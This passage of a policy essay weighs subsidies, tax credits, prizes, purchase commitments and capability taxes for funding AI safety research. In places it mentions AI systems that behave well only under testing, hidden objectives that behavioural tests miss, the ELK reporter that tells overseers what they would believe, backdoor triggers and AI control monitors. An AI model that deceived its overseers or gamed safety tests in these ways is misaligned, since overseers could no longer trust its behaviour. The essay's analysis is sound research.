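A developer that would bear $500 billion of a $100 trillion loss to society should therefore pay 0.5% of the cost of safety research, and the government should pay 99.5%. If society's loss were $10 trillion, the government's share would be 95%. The government doesn't need to know the starting risk or the cost of reducing it to set the subsidy rate, because both cancel out, but both affect how much it spends.

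The table shows what different rates would do under the same illustrative assumptions as before.

| Subsidy rate | Total research | Developers pay | Government pays | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16.1 billion | $16.1 billion | $0 | 2% |
| 25% | $19.0 billion | $14.2 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.5% |
| 50% | $23.0 billion | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion | 1% |
| 90% | $39.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $35.2 billion | 0.2% |
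| 99.5% | $69.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $68.7 billion | 0.01% |

In this model, a subsidy at a low rate reduces risk clearly more than a grant of the same size for public research. Spending $4.7 billion on public research would leave the risk at 2%, while spending it on a 25% subsidy would lower the risk to 1.5%. The advantage shrinks as the subsidy rate rises. At $35.2 billion, the risk is 0.3% with public research and 0.2% with the subsidy, and at $68.7 billion there is almost no difference.

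A 99.5% subsidy is almost the same as public provision. Taxpayers bear nearly all the cost, and the developer has little reason to control it, since a $1 million experiment costs the company $5,000. If the experiment added $6,000 to a product's value, the company would gain by running it even if nobody learned anything about safety from it. The government would have to approve projects, check prices and refuse bad ideas, as a grant agency does. The main difference is that the work happens inside the company, with its staff and its unreleased models. That may be a good reason to pay for the work there, but a contract for specified research seems more sensible than a tax credit.

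### Which developer to subsidize

A government might instead support one developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and every developer loses something if there is a disaster. A developer's odds of not causing one are

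A · (safety compute)^α · (performance)^(−θ),

where performance is B · (performance compute)^β. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β how well each responds to more compute. The strength of the safety-performance tradeoff is θ.

The subsidy in this model lowers the price of compute for one developer, which can use that compute for anything. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions, mostly with two developers, so their claims describe patterns in those results and are not proofs.

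A large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the probability of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so the developer no longer needs to hurry and can spend its subsidized compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise that probability, because the race continues and one competitor has more resources.

Under this formula, using more compute for both safety and performance can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, a 10% risk, and that α and β are 0.5 and θ is 2. If cheap compute leads the developer to double the compute it uses for both safety and performance, the odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, and the risk rises to about 14%. If it doubled only its safety compute, the risk would fall to about 7%. This calculation ignores how rivals react, but it is a strong argument for tying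 a compute credit to safety work.

The large subsidy would also be expensive. Half-price compute for a developer that spends $50 billion a year on chips would cost $25 billion a year, and half price might not be enough to make its rivals give up. Jensen and colleagues add that the result fails if developers value performance for its own sake and not just for winning. A government would also be choosing which company builds the most powerful AI, and it could not make foreign rivals give up as easily.

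If the government can afford only a moderate subsidy, the more productive developer is often the better recipient. When the tradeoff is strong, subsidizing the laggard narrows the gap and leads both developers to cut corners on safety, while subsidizing the leader eases some of the competitive pressure. But when the tradeoff is very strong, subsidizing neither developer is best in the example Jensen and colleagues show. When the tradeoff is weak and any developer can cause a disaster, the laggard is the better recipient, because it would take more risks if the gap widened.

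The case for subsidizing the more cautious developer depends on what "cautious" means. One developer may be more cautious because it believes safety is hard to achieve, while its rival believes it is easy. If their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the developer that thinks safety is hard. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, or if a losing developer can also cause a disaster, subsidizing that developer is no longer reliably the better choice.

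Alternatively, a developer may be cautious because it has more to lose in a disaster. In that case, it is often better to subsidize the less cautious developer, because it cuts safety more sharply to catch up when it falls behind. A blog post on the same kind of model, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, finds this even when the cautious developer is also better at producing safety. It suggests that the result may depend on assuming that developers who are losing the race can cause disasters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause one.

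Neither model accounts for how developers would behave if they knew that being reckless would get them a subsidy. A government that followed the advice literally would give every company a reason to look careless.

Jensen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about moderate subsidies from extreme ones. To pick the right recipient, a government would need to know how strong the tradeoff is, which developers could cause a disaster, and how each would react. It is unlikely to know any of these well enough, so a subsidy open to every developer and limited to safety work looks safer than subsidizing a single company.

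The effect of a subsidy also depends on which company in the supply chain receives it. In Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents, subsidizing the provider of an AI model doesn't make the final products any safer as long as the firms that build on it still do some safety training of their own, because those firms cut back enough to cancel the provider's extra training. The subsidy has to go to the firms unless they have stopped doing safety training, in which case only a subsidy to the provider helps.

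### Research that would have happened anyway

Additionality is the share of subsidized research that would not have happened without the subsidy. In the table above, additionality is only about 15% with a 25% subsidy, because developers would have done $16.1 billion of the $19.0 billion of research anyway.

The best evidence from real tax systems is more favorable. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, studied a 2008 British reform. Britain already gave small and medium-sized companies more generous tax relief for research than large ones, and the reform doubled the limit on a qualifying company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. They compared firms just below the new limit with otherwise very similar firms just above it. The relief lowered the after-tax cost of research by about a fifth, and firms just below the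 limit filed about 76% more patents, though from a low base of roughly one patent a year for every 15 firms.

Across the whole British scheme, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that relief costing £962 million a year between 2006 and 2011 led to about £2.25 billion a year of additional research. In small fields of technology, research that the relief encouraged at one firm also raised patenting at related firms, by about 40% as much as at the firm itself. AI safety is a fairly small field, so subsidizing research there may have similar spillover benefits.

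Frontier developers can easily raise money, however, and the large effects came from companies in industries where cash was short and from companies already doing research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did not measure how large companies responded. They assumed the weakest response consistent with their data on smaller firms, and they warn against applying the main results to firms of every size.

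### Ordinary research under a new name

A company can also claim a subsidy by relabeling its existing spending. China's InnoCom program offers a test of how common this is. Before 2008, a company that reported research spending of at least 5% of its sales, and met some other conditions, could cut its tax rate from 33% to 15%. From 2008 the threshold was 3%, 4% or 6%, depending on the company's size. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that companies' reported spending clustered just above the thresholds. In 2011 the program raised reported research spending by 25% among large firms, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

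Chinese accounts list research as one kind of administrative expense, so Chen and colleagues could check the other kinds separately. Those expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds, as one would expect if companies were relabeling ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of the reported research spending was for something other than research.

Britain had a similar problem with its tax relief for research and development. HMRC, the tax authority, inspected a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies. Around half were at least partly wrong, and 30% were entirely invalid, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). Error and fraud accounted for £1.3 billion, or 17.6%, of the relief that all companies claimed for 2021–22. HMRC gives the example of a restaurant whose adviser persuades it to claim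 for developing recipes.

HMRC now requires companies claiming R&D tax credits to give advance notice, name a company officer and describe the work. It has also increased the number of staff who check claims from about 100 to more than 500. Error and fraud fell to 9.9% for 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), but the losses were still large enough for the head of the National Audit Office to qualify the audit opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts.

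Relabeling would probably be a bigger problem for a safety credit than for a general R&D credit, even though frontier developers have reputations to protect and no need to invent research. A tax inspector can tell research from ordinary work such as writing a recipe, but safety and capability research overlap so much that even specialists would disagree about how to classify some projects. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) already complain of "safety-washing" by companies that receive no special credit for safety research.

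Any written definition would also become outdated quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the US Treasury to modernize a computer-related rule in the ordinary research credit. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request because the old rule may exclude a whole class of modern research, but recommends keeping its protection against abuse.

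### Money freed for capability research

The third leak is that developers in a race could put the money the subsidy saves them into capabilities. This can happen even if every subsidized project is new and is safety research. As the subsidy rate in the table rises from zero to 99.5%, developers' own spending on safety falls from $16.1 billion to $0.3 billion.

Whether a subsidy frees money for other uses depends on how strongly developers respond to the price of research. If a 1% fall in the price makes a company do more than 1% more research, the company spends more of its own money on research, and the subsidy frees none. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that most studies of research tax credits find that a 1% fall in price increases research by 1% to 2%, and their own estimate for smaller firms is about 4%. These figures are for research that companies expected to profit from. Research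 whose only return is a lower risk of catastrophe should respond more weakly, as it does in the table.

Successful safety research may also lead developers to race faster, which in Gan's model cancels part of the benefit. Eligibility rules for a subsidy cannot prevent this, because developers can race faster without misusing the money.

### Eligibility rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, proposed a voluntary 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development, aimed at frontier developers. To limit some of these leaks, the proposal would require a company to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, except for details too sensitive to release. The group planned to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package (Axios, 2025).

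Paying only for spending above a baseline reduces the first and third leaks. Suppose a developer already spends $1 billion a year on safety research, and a 25% credit leads it to spend $1.2 billion. If the credit applies to all $1.2 billion, the government pays $300 million for $200 million of additional research, and the developer's own spending falls by $100 million. If the credit applies only to spending above $1 billion, the government pays $50 million for the same increase, and the developer spends $150 million more of its own money.

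The choice of baseline is difficult. If it is the previous year's spending, a developer that permanently raises its budget to $1.2 billion receives $50 million once and nothing afterward. It could receive more by alternating between $800 million and $1.2 billion, which would earn $100 million every second year without raising its average spending. A fast-growing company would also exceed last year's figure without trying. A fixed baseline avoids the first two problems but soon becomes too low for a growing company. Measuring safety as a share of the company's research compute would allow for growth, provided someone checks both figures.

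Developers also receive no subsidy for research below the baseline. In the illustrative model, suppose four developers share the $69.1 billion equally and the 99.5% subsidy covers only what each spends above its original $4 billion. One of them could save about $4.1 billion by stopping all its safety research, and its own expected loss would rise by only about $0.2 billion because the other three would still be doing so much research. The baseline therefore works only if developers have other reasons to continue their existing research, such as attracting staff and customers.

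Outside audits are the main defense against relabeling. Chen and colleagues find that when companies can easily relabel, a threshold such as InnoCom's can buy real research more cheaply than an ordinary credit, because the government can concentrate its audits on the few companies that apply. When relabeling is rare, the ordinary credit works better. There are already few frontier developers, so a government could have specialists examine every claim under either design, whereas HMRC checked 17% of the 61,000 claims it received in 2023–24.

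The auditors would need to see experiments and compute records as well as invoices, and could also review results later. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a dedicated tax credit for AI safety research and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programs. The threat of repayment would discourage empty claims, but it would be weakest against the worst outcomes, since nobody could collect after a catastrophe.

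A publication rule keeps subsidized research from becoming a private advantage. It also helps auditors, because outside researchers can judge whether they learned anything from a supposed safety project. But it discourages companies from claiming the credit for their most valuable work. If a method also improves a product, a 25% credit may be worth less to the company than keeping the method from rivals, who might use it to build more capable systems.

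Publication can help attackers as well. Anyone who reads how a model's filters detect requests for help with biological weapons also learns how to get around them, and publishing a new way to make a model misbehave is dangerous until developers have fixed the flaw. ARI's proposal allows companies to leave such details out, but if companies decide for themselves what to omit, they can also hide commercial secrets. A government laboratory could read the full version, decide what is too dangerous to publish, and pass the rest to other developers privately or after a delay.

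## Prizes and purchase commitments when success is hard to verify

A tax credit for safety research depends on auditors who can tell safety research from capability research while the work is under way. Pull funding, such as a prize, avoids this problem because the funder judges only the result. A company that relabels its ordinary research as safety research earns nothing unless it delivers what the funder asked for. But the funder must be able to recognize the result, which is fairly easy for a vaccine and very hard for a safe AI system.

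### When to pay for results

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, gave the first formal analysis of the choice between patents, prizes and research contracts. The survey *Prizes vs Patents* explains that the choice depends on what the funder knows and what only the researchers know. A funder can write a sensible contract only if it knows roughly what the research should cost, and can set a sensible prize only if it knows what the result would be worth. A patent requires neither, because customers show what an invention is worth by paying for it. But the patent holder can charge a high price, so fewer people use the invention.

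In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to avoid the high price. The government would auction a patent to learn what companies would pay for it, buy it for at least twice that amount, and release it to everyone. It would sell a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder so that companies had a reason to bid honestly. This might work for a safety method that also improves products. If a method only lowers the risk of catastrophe, companies would bid very little, and doubling the bid would not help much. In the model of voluntary spending, another dollar of safety research was worth 200 times as much to society as to the developer.

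Prizes are most useful when researchers know much more than the funder about their chances of success. Kremer (2001), in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, points out that grant applicants have a reason to exaggerate those chances, whereas people competing for a prize risk their own money. Kremer's example is a US Agency for International Development program that had spent more than $60 million on malaria vaccine research by 1986. One candidate vaccine protected only two of nine volunteers, yet the agency announced a major breakthrough and predicted a vaccine within five years. The agency also funded two other teams despite poor reviews, and prosecutors later charged the leaders of both with theft. Kremer considers this an extreme case and thinks many other grant programs have succeeded.

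Paying for results isn't necessarily cheaper than giving grants. A company will take on a project only if the payment, multiplied by the chance of success, covers the cost, so the prize for a risky project has to be much larger than its budget. If grant administrators choose projects well, the expected cost is about the same either way.

Kremer prefers grants for basic research, because grant recipients have career reasons to publish quickly, while people competing for a prize would rather keep their findings from rivals. In *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 blog post, Delaney adds that secrecy makes teams waste effort repeating one another's intermediate steps. Much alignment research is still basic research, so this secrecy is a substantial drawback of prizes.

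*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 prizes for future achievements, including the Netflix Prize for predicting how customers would rate films. Twelve had been won, after a median of three years. One had paid out in part, two had ended without an award, and three were still open. The paper recommends prizes and gives these as examples, so they may not be typical.

### Stopping the buyer from forcing the price down

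Suppose governments value a new vaccine at $10 a dose and want 100 million doses. Each dose costs $1 to make. The research costs $300 million and has a 50% chance of success. The expected benefit after production costs is $450 million, so the research is worth doing.

Once the vaccine exists, however, the company has already spent the $300 million and will accept any price above $1. If the governments offer $1.50, the company makes $50 million on production and loses $250 million overall. A company that foresees this will not start. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer estimated that a malaria vaccine would have been good value for poor countries at $41 per person, but that a developer would have been lucky to get $2.

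An advance purchase commitment fixes the price before the company invests:

1. Donors publish a specification and sign a binding promise to raise the price of any product that meets it. In the example they would have to promise at least $7 a dose, so that a 50% chance of earning $600 million covers the cost of the research.
2. Companies decide whether to risk their own money.
3. If a company succeeds, a regulator or an expert committee checks the product against the specification.
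4. Countries order doses and pay a small part of the price, and the donors pay the rest.
5. In return, the company agrees to keep its price low after the donors' money runs out.

The promise to pay has to be believable. Kremer argues in his companion paper on design that, given suitable legal language, its credibility depends mainly on the rules for eligibility and pricing, and much less on whether donors put the money in a separate account. If the rules are vague, the buyer can still refuse to pay once the research is finished.

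### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known commitment of this kind was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the program two years later. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the program, review its results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

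Companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. The organizers expected a need for 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million received 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its early sales. Tying the money to promised capacity was important because, with a plain subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

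GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later increased their commitments. By 2016, annual distribution exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved about 700,000 lives. At the program's initial prices, it cost about $83 for each year of healthy life saved, which is very good value.

But these are benefits of the vaccine, and nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, describes such estimates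 as "spreadsheet empirics." An evaluation published by Gavi also found that uptake was much faster than for two other vaccines, but did not attribute this to the commitment alone, because other programs had promoted the vaccine too. Gavi's second evaluation found it plausible that demand would have been high without the commitment.

The effect on innovation is more doubtful. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for poorer countries were in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. According to Gavi's first evaluation, the commitment helped research by showing companies that a large market would remain after it ended, and by leading existing suppliers to develop new versions of their products for that market. In 2019 the Serum Institute of India qualified with a third, cheaper vaccine, but the institute had also received substantial grants.

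Critics also object to the price. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, calculated that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and called most of the money a subsidy to them. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90, but argue that offering too little is worse than offering too much. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 is better than offering $2 even if there is only a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price.

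This history is good evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product made and used, but weak evidence that it can bring about a discovery. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows with a formal model that the right design also depends on how close the product is to completion. For AI safety, the closest parallel is a safeguard that already works but that few developers install.

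### Why alignment is harder to buy

A vaccine trial measures whether vaccinated people get sick, which is almost exactly what the buyer wants to know. A safety test measures how an AI system behaves during the test, but the buyer wants to know how it will behave afterward. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests then refused harmful requests more often on those tests. A contest entrant could raise a score this way without making the model any safer in ordinary use.

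A system could also have an objective that its behavior in tests does not reveal. *Position* (2026), a paper on what regulators can learn from testing, gives behavioral tests its lowest rating as evidence about hidden objectives and rates methods that examine a model's internal workings higher. It argues that commercial haste, national rivalry and convenience push people toward the simpler tests. A prize committee that has to announce a winner by a fixed date would be under similar pressure.

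Some failures may appear only in more capable systems. For example, a method that relies on people checking a model's answers can work well while people understand the answers and fail once they no longer do. A funder in 2026 can't run the most important test because the systems required for it don't exist yet.

Finally, safety methods have no ready buyers. Kremer and colleagues regard the share that countries pay for a vaccine as a useful market test, because it keeps donors from paying for a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. The users of a safety method would be AI developers, whose demand is a poor guide to its value. In a race, developers may reject an effective method because it slows them down, or welcome a weak one because it improves their product.

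AI safety research also has no obvious unit to buy. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* describes a $925 million commitment to buy carbon dioxide removal, which can be counted in tons. A published safety method can be copied for free. A donor could instead promise a payment for each deployed system that uses the method. This would help with the problem that applying safeguards is left to developers, but someone would have to check that the safeguard was running.

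### When gaming the test pays better than research

Suppose a team can enter a contest in one of two ways. Genuine research costs $30 million and wins the prize with a probability of 45%. Gaming the test, by building something that passes without being safe, costs $5 million and wins with probability q. These figures are illustrative. If the prize is R million dollars, the expected profits in millions are

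genuine research: 0.45 · R − 30

gaming: q · R − 5

Genuine research is more profitable than gaming if

R > 25/(0.45 − q).

The prize must also be at least $67 million, or genuine research loses money on average.

| Chance that gaming wins | Prize at which genuine research becomes the best choice |
|---|---|
| 5% | $67 million |
| 10% | $71 million |
| 20% | $100 million |
| 30% | $167 million |
| 40% | $500 million |
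| 45% or more | No prize is large enough |

A prize that is too small can be worse than none. If gaming the test works 20% of the time, it becomes profitable once the prize exceeds $25 million. A $60 million prize would attract only teams that game the test, because on average they would gain $7 million, while teams that do genuine research would lose $3 million.

Raising the prize above $100 million changes what a capable team prefers to do, but it doesn't keep out teams that could never have done the research. An entry that passes the test is genuine about 69% of the time if there is one gamed entry for every genuine one, but only 18% of the time if there are ten.

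The size of the necessary prize depends much more on the chance that gaming works than on its cost. If AI tools made gaming free, the necessary prize would rise only from $100 million to $120 million. If they instead doubled gaming's chance of success to 40%, the prize would have to be $500 million. So a funder with extra money should usually spend it on a better test before increasing the prize.

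### What alignment contests have produced

Alignment contests so far have been small, and most have rewarded ideas instead of working systems. In late 2017 the AI Alignment Prize attracted more than 40 entries in two months. The organizers had planned to give away $5,000 but were pleased enough to split $15,000 among six winners, according to *AI alignment prize winners and next round*.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge," the problem of getting a model to answer honestly when it has information that people lack. In ARC's example, a camera guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. An AI system that controls the building may have information showing that the diamond is gone. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions using the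 system's information. But the reporter could learn to give the answers that a person watching the camera would believe, which would earn the same score whenever people can check the answers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked entrants to propose a training method, then looked for a situation in which it would fail. Entrants did not need a complete solution. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either very promising or hard to break. It also offered prizes for new counterexamples.

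Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers changed when the real situation changed, even if the picture stayed the same. ARC replied that a reporter could game this reward by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the picture.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. When the contest closed, ARC reported 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totaled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. No proposal won a $50,000 prize. Some entries contained ideas new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

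The judges also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards, and said they had no time to correct their mistakes. That is forgivable for a $5,000 prize, but a company deciding whether to spend $30 million would need much more confidence in the judges.

Later in 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities did a quick study of much larger prizes. It guessed that a reasonably successful contest might attract about 175,000 hours of research. A $100 million prize would then cost about $570 an hour if someone won, which is expensive unless the winning answer is extremely valuable. The study's main finding was that the field lacked an important question that outsiders could work on and that had a recognizable answer. Few outsiders will spend years on a problem if winning depends on whether a handful of alignment researchers like their solution.

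A bigger prize might not attract better entries, either. One commenter on the forum version of *AI safety prizes* thought some very well-paid essay contests had produced less than a cheaper book review contest, and that organizers underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. The commenter was more hopeful about purchase commitments.

### Which results a funder could check

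Delaney sorts possible prizes largely by how easily a funder could verify success. The table does the same and adds what each check could miss.

| Target | What a funder can check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware verification | Whether a device works at a stated cost | Later tampering |
| Security | Whether hired attackers can break in | More skilled attackers |
| Machine-checked proofs | Whether every step is valid | Dangers that the theorem doesn't cover |
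| AI control | How many harmful actions a monitor catches | Systems that behave differently from the test model |
| Interpretability | Whether a team finds a flaw that the judges planted | Flaws that nobody planted |
| "Solved alignment" | Whether a panel of experts agrees | Errors that the experts share |

Delaney considers hardware verification the most promising target. The AI Futures Project, for example, has suggested modifying data centers so that they can run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype or promise to buy a certain number of devices. This is the target most like a vaccine, because it has a clear specification and a physical product to count. Governments would be natural buyers if they needed to check that other countries were keeping to an agreed limit on training.

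A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody can win a prize with an invalid one, but the theorem may guarantee less than the funder hoped. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof that alignment is undecidable for sufficiently general systems, meaning that no program can always determine whether such a system is aligned. A prize would have to reward something narrower, such as a proof that a particular component never releases a secret key.

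Delaney suggests a contest to build monitors for AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Each team would use a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one that the organizers had deliberately made untrustworthy. The rules would set a minimum catch rate and a maximum computing budget.

In interpretability, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered about $50,000 for finding a trigger they had hidden in a model. Judging was easy because they already knew the answer. But the field changes quickly, and Delaney warns that a prize for one technique could be irrelevant a year later.

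The other extreme is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment altogether. A varied panel of researchers would award it only if they were highly certain that alignment had been solved. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify such a prize in enough technical detail, and expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single final prize would reward poorly.

The experiment described by the Institute for Progress showed that AI systems already outperform people at some safety problems with a measurable score. The easiest targets to check are therefore often the ones on which AI systems can make progress by themselves. A prize for such a target may go to whoever has the most computing power, in which case buying the computing power directly would be cheaper for the funder.

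A prize can also speed up a race if it rewards capability. Suppose a developer could spend $10 billion on a project with an 8% chance of winning a market worth $100 billion. The expected return is $8 billion, so the developer stays out. If a government offers $5 billion for an intermediate milestone that the developer has a 50% chance of reaching, the expected return rises to $10.5 billion, and the developer joins the race. Heavier spending by the leaders might persuade weaker competitors to drop out, but the rest would go faster. The milestone should therefore be a safety result that doesn't require a more powerful system.

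### Making the test harder to game

The next table shows three remedies applied to the earlier example, in which gaming works 20% of the time. The expected cost is for one team that enters and does genuine research, and it excludes testing and supervision.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Prize needed | Expected cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $100 million | $45 million |
| Adversarial testing | Catches half of the gamed entries that would have won, and wrongly rejects a tenth of the genuine ones | $82 million | $33 million |
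| Half of the prize paid five years later | 25% of gamed winners and 90% of genuine ones still look sound | $83 million | $35 million |
| Grant followed by a prize | Funder pays $20 million toward genuine research | $22 million | $30 million |

In adversarial testing, independent teams try to make a winning entry fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every safety result as provisional until it survives such attempts, and rewarding the testers at least as well as the original discoverers. The testers should use methods that entrants have not seen, and should try the entry on several models, including some stronger than those the entrant had. Even then, tests on today's models can't reveal failures that appear only in later ones.

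Prizes for finding flaws bring in more testers, but they work less well as gaming becomes rarer. Suppose 31% of winning entries are gamed, as they would be with one gamed entry for every genuine one. If a search costs $1 million and exposes a gamed entry half of the time, it succeeds in about 15% of cases, so the reward must be at least $6.5 million to cover the cost. If only 5% of winning entries were gamed, the reward would have to be $40 million. The losing teams could do some of this work more cheaply because they know the problem well. A funder could offer them part of the prize if they show that the winning entry fails.

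Expert panels can judge qualities that no test measures, and can reject an entry that follows the rules but doesn't serve the prize's purpose. But as Delaney notes, entrants may learn to please the judges instead of solving the problem. A panel with broad discretion also brings back the hold-up problem, since researchers have to trust that it won't raise its standards after they have spent their money.

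Delayed payment gives flaws time to appear. A reader of Delaney's post proposed a $1 billion "Rolling Hindsight" prize, under which juries would reward whoever had done most to make things go well in a given year. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, one in each of the ten years that followed, and each jury would have $10 million to award. Work that looked good at first but turned out badly would miss most of the money.

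Delaney adds that a donor with fast-growing investments can afford a larger prize by waiting. Another reader replied that this helps only if the donor's investments grow faster than the researchers' own would. If researchers discount later payments by 10% a year, the delayed prize in the table has to be $106 million instead of $83 million, although the donor can invest the delayed half in the meantime. Delay also fails in the worst case, when a catastrophe is the first sign of a flaw and it is too late for withholding the money to matter.

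Combining grants with prizes looks like the best of these remedies for expensive research. Kremer and colleagues see purchase commitments as a supplement to grants. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2021) study the related problem of a buyer who cannot verify research effort and does not know what the idea will cost to implement. The buyer's best policy is to reward a valuable idea mainly by favoring its inventor for the follow-on contract, and to add a cash prize only if the idea is valuable enough. For AI safety, a government could pay the winning team to apply its method to a larger model, which would give flaws more chances to appear before the team received its full reward.

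In the example, a $20 million grant leaves a genuine team with $10 million of its own money at risk, so a prize of about $22 million is enough to cover that risk. With a prize that size, a team that games the test without a grant loses money. But this works only if the grant pays for real research. If a team can take the $20 million and then game the test for $5 million, the prize needed rises back to $100 million, so the funder has to supervise the work as closely as any other grant agency would.

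## Taxing capability development

Grants, subsidies and prizes pay for safety research but leave capability research as cheap as before. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax charges whoever carries out a harmful activity for the harm it does to others. Suppose a developer could make $2 billion from a training run that raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, the run has an expected cost of $10 billion. The developer would bear only $500 billion of the loss from a catastrophe, so its own expected cost is $50 million and it goes ahead. If it also had to pay the other $9.95 billion in tax, it would cancel the run.

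A tax that decreased with the risk of a training run would also encourage the developer to make the run safer. But no tax authority can measure that risk, so a real tax has to be based on something easier to measure.

### What to tax

| Tax on | Likely effect on capability research |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Slows it directly |
| Chips | Slows it, along with safety research and service to customers |
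| Customers' use of models | Small at first, and may even free chips for research |
| Profits | Small, unless the tax takes more from the winner of a race |

A tax on profits takes a share of the gain from research without making the research unprofitable. If a project costs $1 billion and should bring in $1.5 billion, a 30% tax on the profit cuts the gain from $500 million to $350 million, and the project is still worth doing. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, make the same point about taxing a true windfall, but warn that such profits are hard to capture and that real revenue may be years away. According to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable yet.

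A profits tax could slow a race if it fell mainly on the winner. In Gan's model, if the prize for winning is half of the industry's value, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least about 0.083. If the government took half of the prize, the prize would be a third of the remaining value, and the threshold would fall to about 0.058. That is still far above 0.0025, the threshold for developers acting jointly.

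A tax on AI sales can shift chips from serving customers to research. Suppose an hour on a chip earns a developer $3 from customers and is worth $2.80 in research, so the developer serves customers. A 10% tax on sales reduces the $3 to $2.70, which makes research the better use of the chip. Over several years, however, lower sales would also reduce the reward for building better models, so the tax could eventually reduce research.

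The best-known tax on use is a token tax, a surcharge on the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, would apply it only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else, to avoid distorting AI development. They rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing operations. Sparing development is sensible if the goal is to replace lost taxes on wages, but a government trying to slow dangerous research would want a tax that discourages it. A tax at the point of sale also misses a developer's use of models in its own research, because the developer doesn't sell that use to anyone.

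### When dearer compute makes a race safer

A tax on all compute doesn't necessarily make a race safer, because developers would buy less compute for safety as well as for performance. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster, s, and its performance, p, are

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

p = B · Xp^β

where Xs and Xp are the compute it uses for safety and for performance. As before, α and β measure how well each responds to more compute, and θ is the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

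s = (A/B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ).

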